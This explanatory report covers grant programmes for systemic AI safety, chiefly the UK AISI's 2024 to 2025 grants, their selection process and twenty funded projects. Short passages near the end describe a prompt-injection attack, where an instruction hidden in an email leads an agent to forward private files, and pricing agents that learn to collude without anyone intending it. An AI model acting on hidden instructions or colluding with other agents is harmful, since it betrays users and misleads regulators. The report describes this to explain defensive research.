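# Funding programmes for research on systemic AI safety and society's resilience to AI

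## What this funding is for and how grant programmes work

Systemic AI safety is research on the risks that arise when people use artificial intelligence in institutions, markets and infrastructure, and on measures that work there instead of inside the AI model. Since 2024, governments, foundations and AI companies have set up grant programmes for this research and for a looser group of projects meant to help society cope with AI already in use. The sums range from grants of up to £200,000 to a pledge of $25 billion. A UK government institute gave the grants to twenty named research teams. The pledge, which covers health research as well as AI, comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds about a quarter of the company behind ChatGPT.

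Public and charitable funding is useful here because the benefits spread widely. If one hospital works out how to keep running when its AI software fails, every other hospital benefits, but none of them will pay for the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a large review of the evidence on AI risks, says more generally that diffuse benefits can lead individual organisations to spend too little on resilience.

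### Changing the model or changing its surroundings

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government research body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, first focused on how AI models might be misused or cause accidental harm. According to its 2024 notice, *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, AISI broadened this focus because the danger also depends on the systems and infrastructure in which a model operates.

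AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses misinformation to explain the difference to applicants. A model-focused team might look for a better way to fine-tune a model (train a finished model further) so that its answers are more factual. AISI ruled such proposals out of its call. It wanted to fund system-focused work, such as a study of how to build users' trust in legitimate digital content even while AI output often remains unreliable. This approach can still help when somebody releases a model that nobody has tuned for accuracy.

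*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller theory behind the distinction. It breaks the path from an AI system to damage into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a risky way, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider effects. Model-focused work acts on the first two steps, while "adaptation", in the paper's terms, takes the available AI as given and acts on the other three.

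Their running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into opening up its files. The company can respond in three ways without any change to the language model. It can make staff names and contact details harder to find, so that the attack takes more work (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails and restrict who may see sensitive files (defence). It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that a buyer of the stolen files learns less from them (remedy).

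The argument for adaptation rests partly on the falling cost of training models. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the firm Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As prices fall, more people can build capable models, and a regulator cannot watch them all. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove safeguards from models whose parameters are public. A filter that stops a model from discussing virology may hinder a would-be terrorist, but like other restrictions it also hinders legitimate users, such as students.

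Model-focused work is still needed, and Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to it. System-focused work can also carry risks. Bengio and colleagues point out that a tool for finding weaknesses in software serves attackers as well as defenders, so a grant for cyber defence could end up helping attackers. A funder has to judge which side will gain more, and there is little evidence to base that judgement on.

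### Three terms with loose edges

The AI Security Institute defines systemic AI safety as a field that aims to understand and reduce the broader societal risks of deploying AI, beyond the capabilities of individual models. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic" differently. As Bengio and colleagues note, "systemic risk" in the Act means a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

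Societal resilience is a society's ability to prevent, withstand, recover from and adapt to harms from AI that is already in use. Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by whether they resist a shock, absorb it, help people recover from it or adapt society to the next one. For a cyberattack, a second login check makes a break-in less likely. Dividing a network into separate parts lets critical services keep running while one part is infected. Offline backups let the victim rebuild without paying a ransom, and incident reports to a qualified body help others prepare.

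Not everyone includes prevention in resilience. Bengio and colleagues' glossary definition leaves out resistance and keeps only absorbing, adapting and recovering. Bernardi and colleagues use the term to mean the capacity to adapt. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring resilience to advanced AI, acknowledges that the term is controversial and distinguishes short-term coping, longer-term adjustment and outright transformation of institutions. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) traces the term to ecology, where it referred to a system's ability to absorb change while the relationships between its parts survive, and warns that it could become an empty buzzword in AI governance. The warning seems fair, because a term that covers both backup drives and constitutional reform gives funders wide discretion over what to support.

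AI resilience is the OpenAI Foundation's name for one of its programmes. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads it, lists four areas: biological defence, cyber defence, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, also counts AI's economic impact as part of the wider agenda, though the foundation runs that work as a separate programme. So the label takes in model safety, which AISI had set against systemic safety. (Confusingly, AISI headed the announcement of its own systemic grants "Strengthening AI resilience".)

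A few projects show how differently funders draw the line:

- Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford received a UK systemic safety grant for "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model". The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes a strand of work on AI decision theory, apparently this project, that should lead AI systems to make safer and more aligned choices. That sounds like work on the AI itself, yet AISI funded it as systemic.
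- Yali Du at King's College London won a grant from the same programme to evaluate how groups of AI agents cooperate. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with limited supervision.) Here the setting around each agent consists largely of other agents. The case for calling this systemic is better, since tests of one model alone could miss what happens when several interact.
- A proposal in alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, could count as AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation. AISI created a different fund for such research, The Alignment Project, which Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes.

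A total for "resilience funding" therefore depends on whose definition one uses. Counting by programme name would include the Oxford decision theory project and exclude The Alignment Project, although both concern how AI systems behave.

### From priorities to evaluation

In setting up a grant programme, a funder first decides which harms matter to it and whether a grant could help address them. The societal resilience team at the AI Security Institute (AISI), for instance, looks for serious harms from current or near-term AI that it can feasibly track and mitigate, according to the institute's *Navigating the uncharted*.

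If the funder wants competition, it then publishes a call that sets out the subject, who may apply, the maximum grant and the deadline. Reviewers screen the applications, and a panel often then compares those that remain. It matters who makes the final decision, because the best science may not be what the funder most needs. For the UK systemic grants, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, which supports business innovation, administered the review. Both are part of the public funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The AI Safety Institute (AISI) kept the final decision, according to its *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024).

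Once a funder approves a project, an award agreement sets the budget, timetable and conditions. The funder then monitors the work. UK grantees had to report on their spending and progress every quarter, and the funder could suspend a grant if the reports were late or poor. Evaluation is separate from monitoring, because a team can file every report on time and still produce a study that nobody uses.

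Funders can award money in several ways, and often combine them. An open call lets anyone eligible compete. It can reach people the funder does not know, which AISI gave as one of its aims, but it takes up a lot of time for reviewers and unsuccessful applicants. For an invited grant, the funder approaches an organisation directly. This is quicker and makes sense where only a few groups can do the work, but it favours groups the funder already knows. Zaremba's essay mentions grants in preparation and no call for applications, which would fit invited grants, but it does not explain how the foundation found the recipients.

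Seed grants are small, short grants that test whether an idea deserves more funding. AISI planned a second phase for this reason and expected the first projects to guide its later choices. A twelve-month seed grant can reasonably be judged on whether it helped someone decide what to fund next, but not on whether it made a national power grid safer. Prizes reward results instead of funding work in advance, so entrants bear more of the risk of failure. In October 2026, the UK government promised £15 million for a prize for AI solutions to public policy problems, starting with healthcare.

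In-kind support is help given as product access, computing credits or staff time. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, will offer up to £200 million of credits for their models to a new British biosecurity initiative. The government is putting £100 million into the initiative's laboratory. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives a figure of up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, apparently the sum of these two amounts. If so, two thirds of that total is access to the companies' own products. Credits can be very useful to a laboratory, but they cannot pay a technician's salary, and their cash value depends on prices the donor sets.

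### Pledge, award and disbursement

A pledge is money a funder has promised without naming a recipient. An award is money it has assigned to a specific recipient, and a disbursement is money it has paid out.

For example, a ministry might pledge £10 million at a summit in May. The next spring it awards £200,000 to each of twenty teams for a year's work, £4 million in all. It pays in instalments once it has seen progress. After six months, eighteen teams have received £100,000 each and two that are behind schedule have received £50,000 each, so the ministry has disbursed £1.9 million. A newspaper could truthfully report £10 million pledged, £4 million awarded or £1.9 million disbursed. Adding the pledge to the awards to get £14 million would be wrong because it counts the £4 million twice. The remaining £6 million may go to later projects, or a new minister may cancel it.

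Real programmes have gaps of this kind by design. AISI's Challenge Fund, a later scheme, normally pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on their milestones, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The gap is far larger at the OpenAI Foundation. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation pledged $25 billion across health and AI resilience in October 2025, planned to spend $1 billion or more across several fields in 2026, and disbursed about $7.6 million in 2024. In June 2026 Zaremba reported that the foundation was still finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants. These figures cover different years and purposes, so subtracting one from another would not show what remains, but they do show that a pledge is a poor guide to what researchers have received.

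Even careful sources can lead to this confusion. Bengio and colleagues list the $25 billion pledge in the same paragraph as the UK seed grants, which they put at "up to £4 million". That smaller figure is the total if all twenty teams receive the maximum grant.

### Output, outcome and counterfactual

An output is something a project produces, such as a paper, a dataset or a piece of software. An outcome is what changes because of it. Suppose a grant pays for a tool that helps newsrooms spot fake images. The tool is an output. If editors use it and publish fewer fakes, that is an outcome.

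Even then the grant may deserve little credit, because without it the newsrooms might have bought a commercial detector that worked just as well. AISI asks Challenge Fund applicants to offer research that would not otherwise occur, but an applicant's word is weak evidence. Comparing funded teams with similar teams that narrowly missed a grant would give stronger evidence, and a lottery among applicants of similar merit would give stronger evidence still. AISI reserved the right to use partial randomisation in shortlisting for its systemic grants, but it mentioned this as a way to handle a large number of applications, not as a way to measure effects.

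Resilience is hard to measure because success often means that something bad did not happen. A city that suffers no AI-assisted attack on its water supply may have prepared well, or nobody may have tried to attack it. Researchers can partly measure resilience through drills, simulations and trials of single measures. Bernardi and colleagues want societies to use such checks to decide whether to expand, change or drop a measure. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI-related harms, so funders often have no proven measure to fund and must pay for testing as well.

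### Main dates, 2024 to 2026

- May 2024: The UK announces its systemic AI safety grants around the AI Seoul Summit, as Computer Weekly reported.
- 15 October 2024: AISI's six-week call is open, with a deadline of 26 November, according to the *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024).
- 5 February 2025: The first UK grants are due to begin, on the timetable in the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*.
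- 5 March 2025: AISI opens the Challenge Fund, a £5 million programme according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.
- October 2025: The OpenAI Foundation pledges $25 billion for health and AI resilience together.
- December 2025: The foundation awards $40.5 million to 208 US community organisations after an open call, as the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records.
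- 19 February 2026: OpenAI commits $7.5 million to The Alignment Project.
- June 2026: Zaremba sets out the AI Resilience programme.
- 10 September 2026: Humanity AI (2026), an initiative of ten philanthropies, opens a $10 million call for community-led projects in the United States.
- 1 October 2026: The OpenAI Foundation names 163 nonprofits that will share another $50 million, in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).
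- 24 October 2026: The UK government announces about £600 million of AI funding, including an extra £120 million for AISI, alongside HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

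## The UK Systemic AI Safety Grants: the call and the selection

Technology secretary Michelle Donelan announced the UK programme at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. The government would offer up to £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. Until then AISI had mainly tested AI models. In the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, Donelan reasoned that with model testing under way, the next job was to make AI safe across the whole of society. The programme's leaders at AISI would be Christopher Summerfield, its research director, and Shahar Avin, a researcher who was joining on secondment and had worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

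The AI Safety Institute (AISI) at first called the scheme "fast grants". Applicants waited almost five months for it to open, and in the meantime Labour won the general election. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, the new government supplied the detail on aims and timetable. On 15 October 2024 Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, opened a first phase worth £4 million. AISI hoped to fund about 20 projects with up to £200,000 each for 12 months, and the government kept the other £4.5 million for later phases.

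Kyle gave a different reason for much the same research. In the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, he said he wanted to speed up the adoption of AI, and that this depended on public trust. The two aims can conflict. For example, a study that finds an AI tool unsafe for hospitals does what Donelan wanted, but it could lower public confidence, at least in the short run, when Kyle hoped to raise it.

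### How AISI set its priorities

The body now called the AI Security Institute listed three goals for phase one when it opened the call. It wanted to gain an initial understanding of the risks of deploying frontier AI (the most capable models) in key sectors, to build a larger community of researchers working on those risks, and to find promising mitigations that it could promote in later phases.

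AISI's FAQ for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, lists two goals instead of three: crowdsourcing ideas and building a research community. "Crowdsourcing" is a fair description, because AISI had not decided which risks mattered most and wanted applicants to help it rank both the risks and the possible responses. It would judge phase one largely by whether the projects identified good subjects for larger grants and whether the teams developed a shared understanding of the field.

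AISI wanted to prepare for rapid progress in AI research and much wider adoption over the following two to five years, roughly late 2026 to late 2029. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* lists what this might include: wider use of AI across the economy, and models that act on behalf of their users, produce better audio and video, adapt to each user's tastes and beliefs, and interact with one another more often. AISI was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive.

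This horizon suits a small grant, because in 12 months a team can observe how police call handlers use an AI assistant, but not an economy that AI runs by itself. The assumption about agents has also held up well so far, as AISI published an analysis of 177,000 tools for AI agents in 2026. The drawback of the short horizon is that courts and schools change slowly, so research on how they should adapt may need to start long before the AI in question exists.

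The AI Security Institute (AISI) thanked UKRI and "multiple external researchers" for contributing to the programme but did not name the researchers, so readers cannot check their fields or employers. Its reading list is more informative. It includes work on safety engineering, harms from AI agents and sociotechnical research, which studies a technology together with the people and organisations that use it. It also includes the paper by Bernardi and colleagues on societal adaptation. AISI largely followed that paper's argument for acting outside the model.

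### Five areas that cut across sectors

In *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, AISI offered a list of topics as a starting point and encouraged applicants to propose others. The list begins with five areas that are not specific to any one sector.

**Monitoring.** AISI asked which parts of society advanced AI was most likely to affect, and how people who spot a risk could tell those able to act on it, for example through incident reports. It also asked what this work could borrow from climate science, epidemiology and finance, such as simulations and stress tests. A bank stress test estimates whether a bank would survive a severe recession. An AI version might estimate how many operations a hospital would cancel if its software failed for a week.

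**Markets for AI risk.** The main example was insurance. If an insurer charges a company more for using an untested AI system, the company has a reason to test it. But insurers rely heavily on past claims to set prices, and a new kind of catastrophe has none. AISI wanted better ways to price these rare, enormous losses and the ongoing harms that fall on particular communities.

**Infrastructure for AI agents.** AISI suggested identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. If an agent placed a fraudulent order, for example, an identifier would let the shop trace whose agent it was. AISI also wanted researchers to take theoretical work on collusion between AI systems and test it in real sectors. It asked how self-modification, a model's ability to change itself, would affect how agents deal with one another. That last question seems an odd fit for a call that preferred near-term capabilities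 and work outside the model.

**Governance tools** could be technical or institutional. AISI asked whether the organisations responsible for a risk could use privacy-preserving technology to monitor it in real time without exposing private data. It also asked what a circuit breaker for AI would look like. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices fall too fast, which gives people time to work out what is happening.

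**Over- and under-reliance.** A company that relies too much on AI may act on wrong answers or have no plan for when the system is unavailable. AISI also counted too little reliance as a problem. A clinic that refuses to use a well-tested diagnostic tool may miss illnesses that the tool would have caught.

### Ten sectors

For each of ten sectors, AISI also described some worries and suggested research:

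| Sector | Main worries | Research AISI suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy and media | Manipulation of public opinion, loss of trust in institutions | Ways to measure and strengthen trust in democratic processes |
| Education | Worse learning, disruption to exams and coursework | A system for gathering evidence on frontier AI in education |
| Economy and labour market | AI that replaces workers instead of helping them | Retraining, and measures that make workers more valuable |
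| Health, biosafety and biosecurity | Unclear responsibility for AI in healthcare, biological advances that help attackers | Maps of who owns which risk, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of pathogens |
| Finance and insurance | Collusion and insider trading by AI tools, perhaps without human intent | Simulated failures, live market monitoring, better pricing of AI risks |
| Legal | Users who misunderstand the tools, fake evidence, unclear liability | Training for judges, tools to assess doubtful evidence |
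| Emergency services | Help sent to the wrong place, many failures at once in a crisis | Data checks, staff training, better incentives |
| Transport | Several transport systems failing together | Methods to estimate how much AI adds to that risk |
| Food, water and energy | More centralised control, so that one failure or attack does more damage | Ways to monitor and reduce the risk |
| Communications and IT | AI that finds and exploits weaknesses in infrastructure | Automated detection of attacks and response to them |

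The list has no ranking of sectors and no separate budget for each. This left room for ideas AISI had not thought of, but it also meant that a proposal on school exams competed directly with one on the water supply. AISI did not wait for proof of harm before including a sector. It included democracy, for instance, while acknowledging that evidence of AI's current effect on it was limited.

### The model problem statement

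AISI also wrote out one problem in full to show applicants how to argue for a project. The problem was how to classify and monitor people's reliance on AI models, and which tools might help people rely appropriately on legal and medical information from AI.

In *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, AISI cited OpenAI's claim that more than 90% of Fortune 500 companies used GPT-4 as a sign that AI agents were becoming part of society. This is weak support, since a company can draft emails with GPT-4 without running any agents. AISI also cited past incidents, including some with self-driving cars, as evidence that excessive reliance on AI can lead to severe harm that spreads from one system to another. But AI advice can also cut costs and give more people access to help, so the goal could not simply be to use AI less.

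From there AISI narrowed the problem to law and medicine. It expected chatbots to play a part in more critical decisions within two to five years. The danger to individuals was already plain: someone who follows bad advice about a drug or a court deadline can suffer badly. Nobody could say what would happen to a health service or a court system in which large numbers of people did so. According to AISI, public bodies and industry associations lacked three things they would need to find out:

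- information on how much people use AI for medical and legal questions
- standard measures of appropriate reliance, and quality checks to go with them
- scenarios of how AI use could affect the basic functioning of the two sectors

AISI then explained why existing research did not fill the gaps. Researchers had built benchmarks such as MedQA and LegalBench, which test whether a model can answer medical or legal questions. But a model that gets one question in ten wrong has the same benchmark score at a clinic where doctors check every answer as at one where they check none, even though patients at the second clinic face much more danger. Some datasets of real chatbot conversations included legal and medical advice, but AISI considered them limited. Indicators of the kind it wanted existed for online information under the EU's Digital Services Act, but not for law or medicine. Scenarios for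 advanced AI were still mostly written descriptions, without the numerical models that climate scientists use.

A good proposal could address any one of these gaps. A team might give a hundred doctors a set of cases and an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong, and count how often they follow its bad advice. This would measure reliance without changing the model. A proposal to raise the assistant's MedQA score would have fallen outside the call. AISI also argued that most critical infrastructure had the same gaps, so a measure that worked for doctors might be useful to people who run power stations.

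The example shows how to justify a question but gives less guidance on how to answer one, because it has no method, budget or test of success. Applicants had to supply those themselves.

### Eligibility, costs and scoring

Researchers from any field and at any career stage could apply, but AISI required the project lead to work for a UK organisation that could receive UKRI funding or government subsidies. This could be a university, business, civil society group or public body. Independent researchers first had to get a job at one of these. Researchers abroad could join as co-leads but could not take over if the UK lead left. Up to 30% of a grant could go to international partners, or £60,000 of a £200,000 grant. UKRI paid the full grant to the UK organisation, which then passed on the partners' share.

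Each person could lead one application and co-lead one other. There was no limit for institutions, and large universities did well. Oxford is listed first on three of the 20 winning projects, and Edinburgh and King's College London on two each.

Applicants needed only a rough budget at first, and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) gave shortlisted teams until 9 January 2025 to send a detailed one. If a team hired a subcontractor, the grant would normally cover 80% of the full economic cost (the direct cost plus a share of overheads), and the team's own organisation would have to pay the rest. Partner organisations were supposed to contribute money or help, and could usually claim only small expenses such as travel. AISI also offered computing resources where a project needed them, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge.

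AISI ruled out grant extensions except where equality law required them, and teams had to cover any overspend themselves. AISI planned to decide by mid-January and start the grants on 5 February, leaving winners about three weeks to prepare. A university that had to advertise and fill a post could lose several months of a 12-month grant. This probably favoured groups that already had staff in place, even though the programme hoped to attract people new to the field.

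Teams kept the intellectual property from their work. In return, they had to make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public, and to release any software as open source unless UKRI agreed otherwise. Open release makes it easier for a hospital or council to try a tool, but may put off a start-up that hopes to sell one.

AISI wanted proposals to be "innovative, relevant, feasible, and actionable", and had said in May that it would prioritise concrete approaches to significant risks. The FAQ gives no scoring scale or weights and refers applicants to separate guidance, so it does not explain how a reviewer should compare a bold idea that may well fail with a modest one that will almost certainly produce something.

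### From 300 applications to 20

The call closed at 11:59 pm on 26 November 2024, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 300 applications. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024) records that UKRI had openly invited academics and people from industry and charities to review them. First-stage reviewers could not come from UKRI or AISI. They had from 28 November until noon on 5 December to score the applications, and UKRI expected this to take each reviewer about three hours. More than 150 reviewers took part and narrowed the applications to 82.

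If 150 people each spent three hours, they had 450 hours for 300 applications, or an hour and a half for each one. If three people read each application (UKRI's request does not give the number), each reader had half an hour per application. That is enough to spot a proposal that is out of scope or badly thought through, but much less adequate for judging whether a new way to monitor AI agents in a telecom network would work. This quick reading eliminated about three quarters of the applicants. That may be reasonable for a seed grant, since a slower review would have cost more and delayed the research.

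AISI's announcement of the results does not mention the partial lottery that it had kept as an option.

An expert panel then assessed the 82 shortlisted applications for merit and potential impact. Its chair was Siân John, a member of UKRI's research council EPSRC and chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group. AISI chose the final 20, about a quarter of the shortlist and fewer than 7% of all applications.

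The official timetable scheduled the panel for early January 2025 and the decisions for mid-January. The UK government expected to confirm the winners at the end of January and award the grants in February, with an intended start date of 5 February. AISI published the list of winners on 3 April 2025. The announcement doesn't include a start date, so it is unclear when work began. It describes what the projects will do "over the next 12 months", which could mean that some began later than planned.

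A university is listed first in 17 of the 20 entries. The first-listed organisations in the other three are the Alan Turing Institute, the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive (the UK's workplace safety regulator) and the company Newton's Tree. A few more companies appear as partners. AISI had wanted ideas from entrepreneurs and civil society, and hoped to fund groups it knew little about. It did not publish a breakdown of the applicants, so it is hard to say whether those groups applied and were rejected or did not apply.

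### Who made the final choice

Outside reviewers and the panel did most of the sifting, but the government made the final decision through AISI, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then run by Kyle. AISI was to base its selection on the panel's recommendations and the programme's objectives. Because it also had to consider the objectives, it could turn down a proposal that the panel had rated highly.

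It is hard to tell whether AISI used that discretion. EPSRC's general guidance for panel members (2021) describes panels that rank proposals for funding by how well each meets the criteria, but AISI's announcement contains no such ranking. AISI may have taken the panel's top 20, which would make the final step a formality, or it may have dropped the fourth and taken the thirtieth. EPSRC usually publishes the names of panel members a month after a meeting, but AISI's announcement names only the chair.

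In May 2024 the UK government named the Alan Turing Institute as a partner in delivering the programme, and the following year its researchers won a grant. Outsiders might want to know whether the institute had a say in the selection. There is no evidence that it did, and by October 2024 the official notices listed only EPSRC and Innovate UK as delivery partners. UKRI also requires everyone involved in its funding decisions to declare their interests. Even so, AISI could have prevented the question by briefly explaining how it handled the potential conflict of interest.

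There is a good case for letting AISI choose. A panel that scores proposals one by one could end up with six similar studies of misinformation in its top 20 and nothing on transport. AISI wanted a spread of subjects, which requires someone to look at the whole set. It also wanted governments to use the results quickly, and its staff probably know better than most outside academics what officials need. The final list doesn't look like an attempt to protect the government from criticism. AISI funded research on the risks of AI in local government decisions, for example, and the duty to share findings makes it harder to bury an unwelcome result. But AISI could still have published the panel's ranking and given a short reason wherever it chose differently.

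## What the twenty UK projects studied and produced

AI agents were the most popular subject among the 20 winners, and six of the project titles mention them. The AI Security Institute sorted the awards into seven broad themes when it announced them in April 2025. Grouped more narrowly, so that each project appears once, they look like this:

| Subject | Organisations and first-named lead | What the project set out to study |
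|---|---|---|
| AI agents | Oxford (Adel Bibi) | Tests and certificates for agents that operate computers |
| | Edinburgh (Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone) | Agents that compete and cooperate in games |
| | Leeds (Syed A. R. Zaidi) | Agents that make decisions in telecom networks |
| | King's College London (Yali Du) | Cooperation in groups of agents |
| Work and skills | Queen Mary University of London (Gina Neff) | Workplace skills for countering AI risks (WAIS) |
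| | King's College London, Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics (Caitlin Bentley) | Skills of people who work with AI-controlled machinery |
| | Cambridge, Anglia Ruskin (Brian Sheil) | Safe use of AI by public sector staff |
| Information | Alan Turing Institute (Alexander Babuta) | AI-enabled disinformation and public disorder |
| | Oxford, McGill, Mila (Michael Bronstein) | AI agents that help check information |
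| Privacy | Southampton, University College London, Queensland University of Technology (Shoaib Ehsan) | AI that works out where a photo was taken (PRIV-LOC) |
| | Glasgow, Edinburgh (Mark McGill) | AI in smart wearable devices (WearAI) |
| Single sectors | Health and Safety Executive, Emlyn Square (Martin Thomson) | AI at high-hazard sites (SAFEHAZ) |
| | Newton's Tree (Haris Shuaib) | Language models in clinical care (CLIO) |
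| | Ulster (John Keers) | AI agents in judges' decisions |
| | Edinburgh (Alexander Serb) | An AI guide to investment strategies (AEGIS) |
| | Coventry (Qian Lu) | Artificial data in the development of self-driving vehicles |
| Incidents and accountability | Nottingham (Carl Macrae) | How to investigate AI incidents and learn from them |
| | East Anglia, Sussex (Farhana Ferdousi Liza) | Resilience and accountability in the use of AI (BRA(AI)N) |
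| Secure computing | Imperial College London (Marios Kogias) | Confidential use of AI models (C3Infer) |
| Decision-making | Oxford (Nick Hawes) | AI help with hard choices |

AISI's announcement does not list the size of each award. If the four projects in the first group each received the maximum of £200,000, they would get £800,000 in total, a fifth of the £4 million maximum for all 20.

### Funded topics and gaps

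The interest in agents matches the call. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* devoted one of its five general headings to agents and listed harms that could arise between a person and an agent, between an agent and the outside world, between two agents, or in a whole population of them. The Oxford project on computer-operating agents deals mainly with harm between an agent and the outside world. The teams at Leeds, Edinburgh and King's College London study how agents interact with one another. The call also asked for identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring, but none of these appears in the project titles. Judging by the titles, AISI funded more research on how agents behave than on ways to keep track of them.

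Three awards went to projects on work. AISI's call had mostly raised economic issues in this area, such as how AI could help with retraining, but its announcement describes studies of automation's effect on operators' skills, training for union workers on AI risks, and the risks of AI in local government decisions. The study of operators' skills fits just as well under the call's heading on over-reliance, because a ship's operator who has let software steer for a year may have lost the skill to take over when it fails.

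Two projects were on misinformation, and there was at least one each on health, finance, law, transport and telecoms. The Imperial project, C3Infer, fits the call's interest in privacy-preserving technology. It studies inference, the stage at which a trained model answers a question. For example, a hospital might want an answer from a company's model without showing the company its patient records, while the company wants to keep the model secret from the hospital.

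No title mentions insurance, biosecurity, emergency services, or the supply of food, water and energy. No title mentions the automated detection of cyberattacks, which AISI had suggested, either. Projects may still cover subjects that their titles don't mention. For example, the announcement includes education among the sectors covered, but it isn't clear which project covers it. SAFEHAZ might also touch on energy, because high-hazard industries usually include oil and gas.

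The lack of an insurance project is a pity, because the call listed insurance under two headings and insurers could apply good research directly by changing their prices. The lack of a biosecurity project is easier to understand, since £200,000 pays for little laboratory work. It could, however, have paid for work on software that screens DNA orders.

AISI did not publish a breakdown of the 300 applications by subject, so it may have received no proposals on water or insurance, or it may have rejected weak ones. Some gaps were also hard to avoid, because the call had 15 headings and AISI made only 20 awards, including four on the behaviour of agents and three on work.

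AISI had invited applicants to propose their own topics, and several winners did. Two projects study privacy, which had no heading in the call. Under transport, AISI had asked about several systems failing at once and about bias in planning, but the Coventry team chose to study AI-generated data for developers of self-driving vehicles. This data could become a systemic problem if several manufacturers used the same software to generate road scenes. If the software rarely produced a cyclist in snow at night, for example, all their vehicles might share the same weakness.

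The Edinburgh finance project is harder to match to the work AISI wanted, which was to simulate failures, check AI tools used in finance and monitor markets. The project's name, AEGIS, stands for "Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies", which sounds like a tool for investors. The team may well be studying the risks of such tools, but neither the title nor AISI's brief summary makes that clear.

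### Projects close to the model-focused side

The call excluded work aimed at AI models themselves. One way to apply that rule is to ask whether a measure would still help if somebody else released an AI system without it. Training for hospital staff would, but a technique that makes one company's agents more cooperative would not, because other companies could still sell uncooperative ones.

The Edinburgh games project is partly about the AI itself and partly about its effects on society. AISI's summary describes it as a study of how competition or collusion between agents might emerge without any designer intending it. Suppose two shops let AI agents set their prices, and each agent learns that if it cuts its price, the other will too. Both may settle on high prices. A test of either agent alone would find nothing wrong, so a competition regulator would need to know what to look for in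 the market as a whole. But according to its title, the project also aims to improve the agents' behaviour, which sounds much more like work on the AI. Games are also a simplified setting, whereas AISI had asked for tests of collusion in real sectors. The Leeds project on telecom networks comes closer to that.

Bibi explains the Oxford project on AI agents that operate computers in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*. Companies already use such agents to send emails, book travel and make bank transactions. An attacker might, for instance, hide an instruction in an email that makes the agent forward private files. Bibi's team wants to develop new ways to evaluate these agents, identify the points where an attacker could interfere, and work towards certification and defences.

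Certification could work outside the model. If banks refused to deal with uncertified agents, an unsafe agent could do damage in fewer places, whoever built it. Other defences could work inside or outside the model. A developer might train the agent to ignore hidden instructions, or the bank might require a person to approve every large payment. The approval rule would protect customers from a much wider range of agents.

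AISI's summary described Hawes's project with the philosopher Ruth Chang as improving AI decision theory. Hawes's own account makes the project look more systemic, because he starts from the people who ask AI for help with life-changing decisions. He wants to build decision-support software that reflects their own values.

The "parity" in the project's title comes from Chang's philosophy. Suppose someone is choosing between careers in law and music and finds neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the matter. Often it does not, and Chang would then say that the careers may be on a par: comparable, but neither better nor equal. Software that scores every option and picks the highest will miss this. A tool that recognised parity could explain what is at stake and leave the decision to the person, which would guard against over-reliance on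 AI. That makes the grant easier to defend as systemic, although Hawes's team is building an AI system.

Bronstein's project raises a similar problem. AISI had used misinformation as an example to explain its rule, and had excluded attempts to make a model's answers more factual. It then funded agents that help users judge whether content is reliable. These belong in the programme because they would help people with content from any source. But the agents have to get facts right themselves, and the team may need to do some of the excluded kind of work to make them accurate.

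### The Turing Institute's study of AI in crises

The Alan Turing Institute's project studied how AI contributes to confusion and violence after attacks, riots and military strikes, and how governments and companies should respond. The institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published the resulting report, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, in February 2026. Sam Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald wrote it, according to *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. AISI had named Stockwell and Janjeva as leads on the award.

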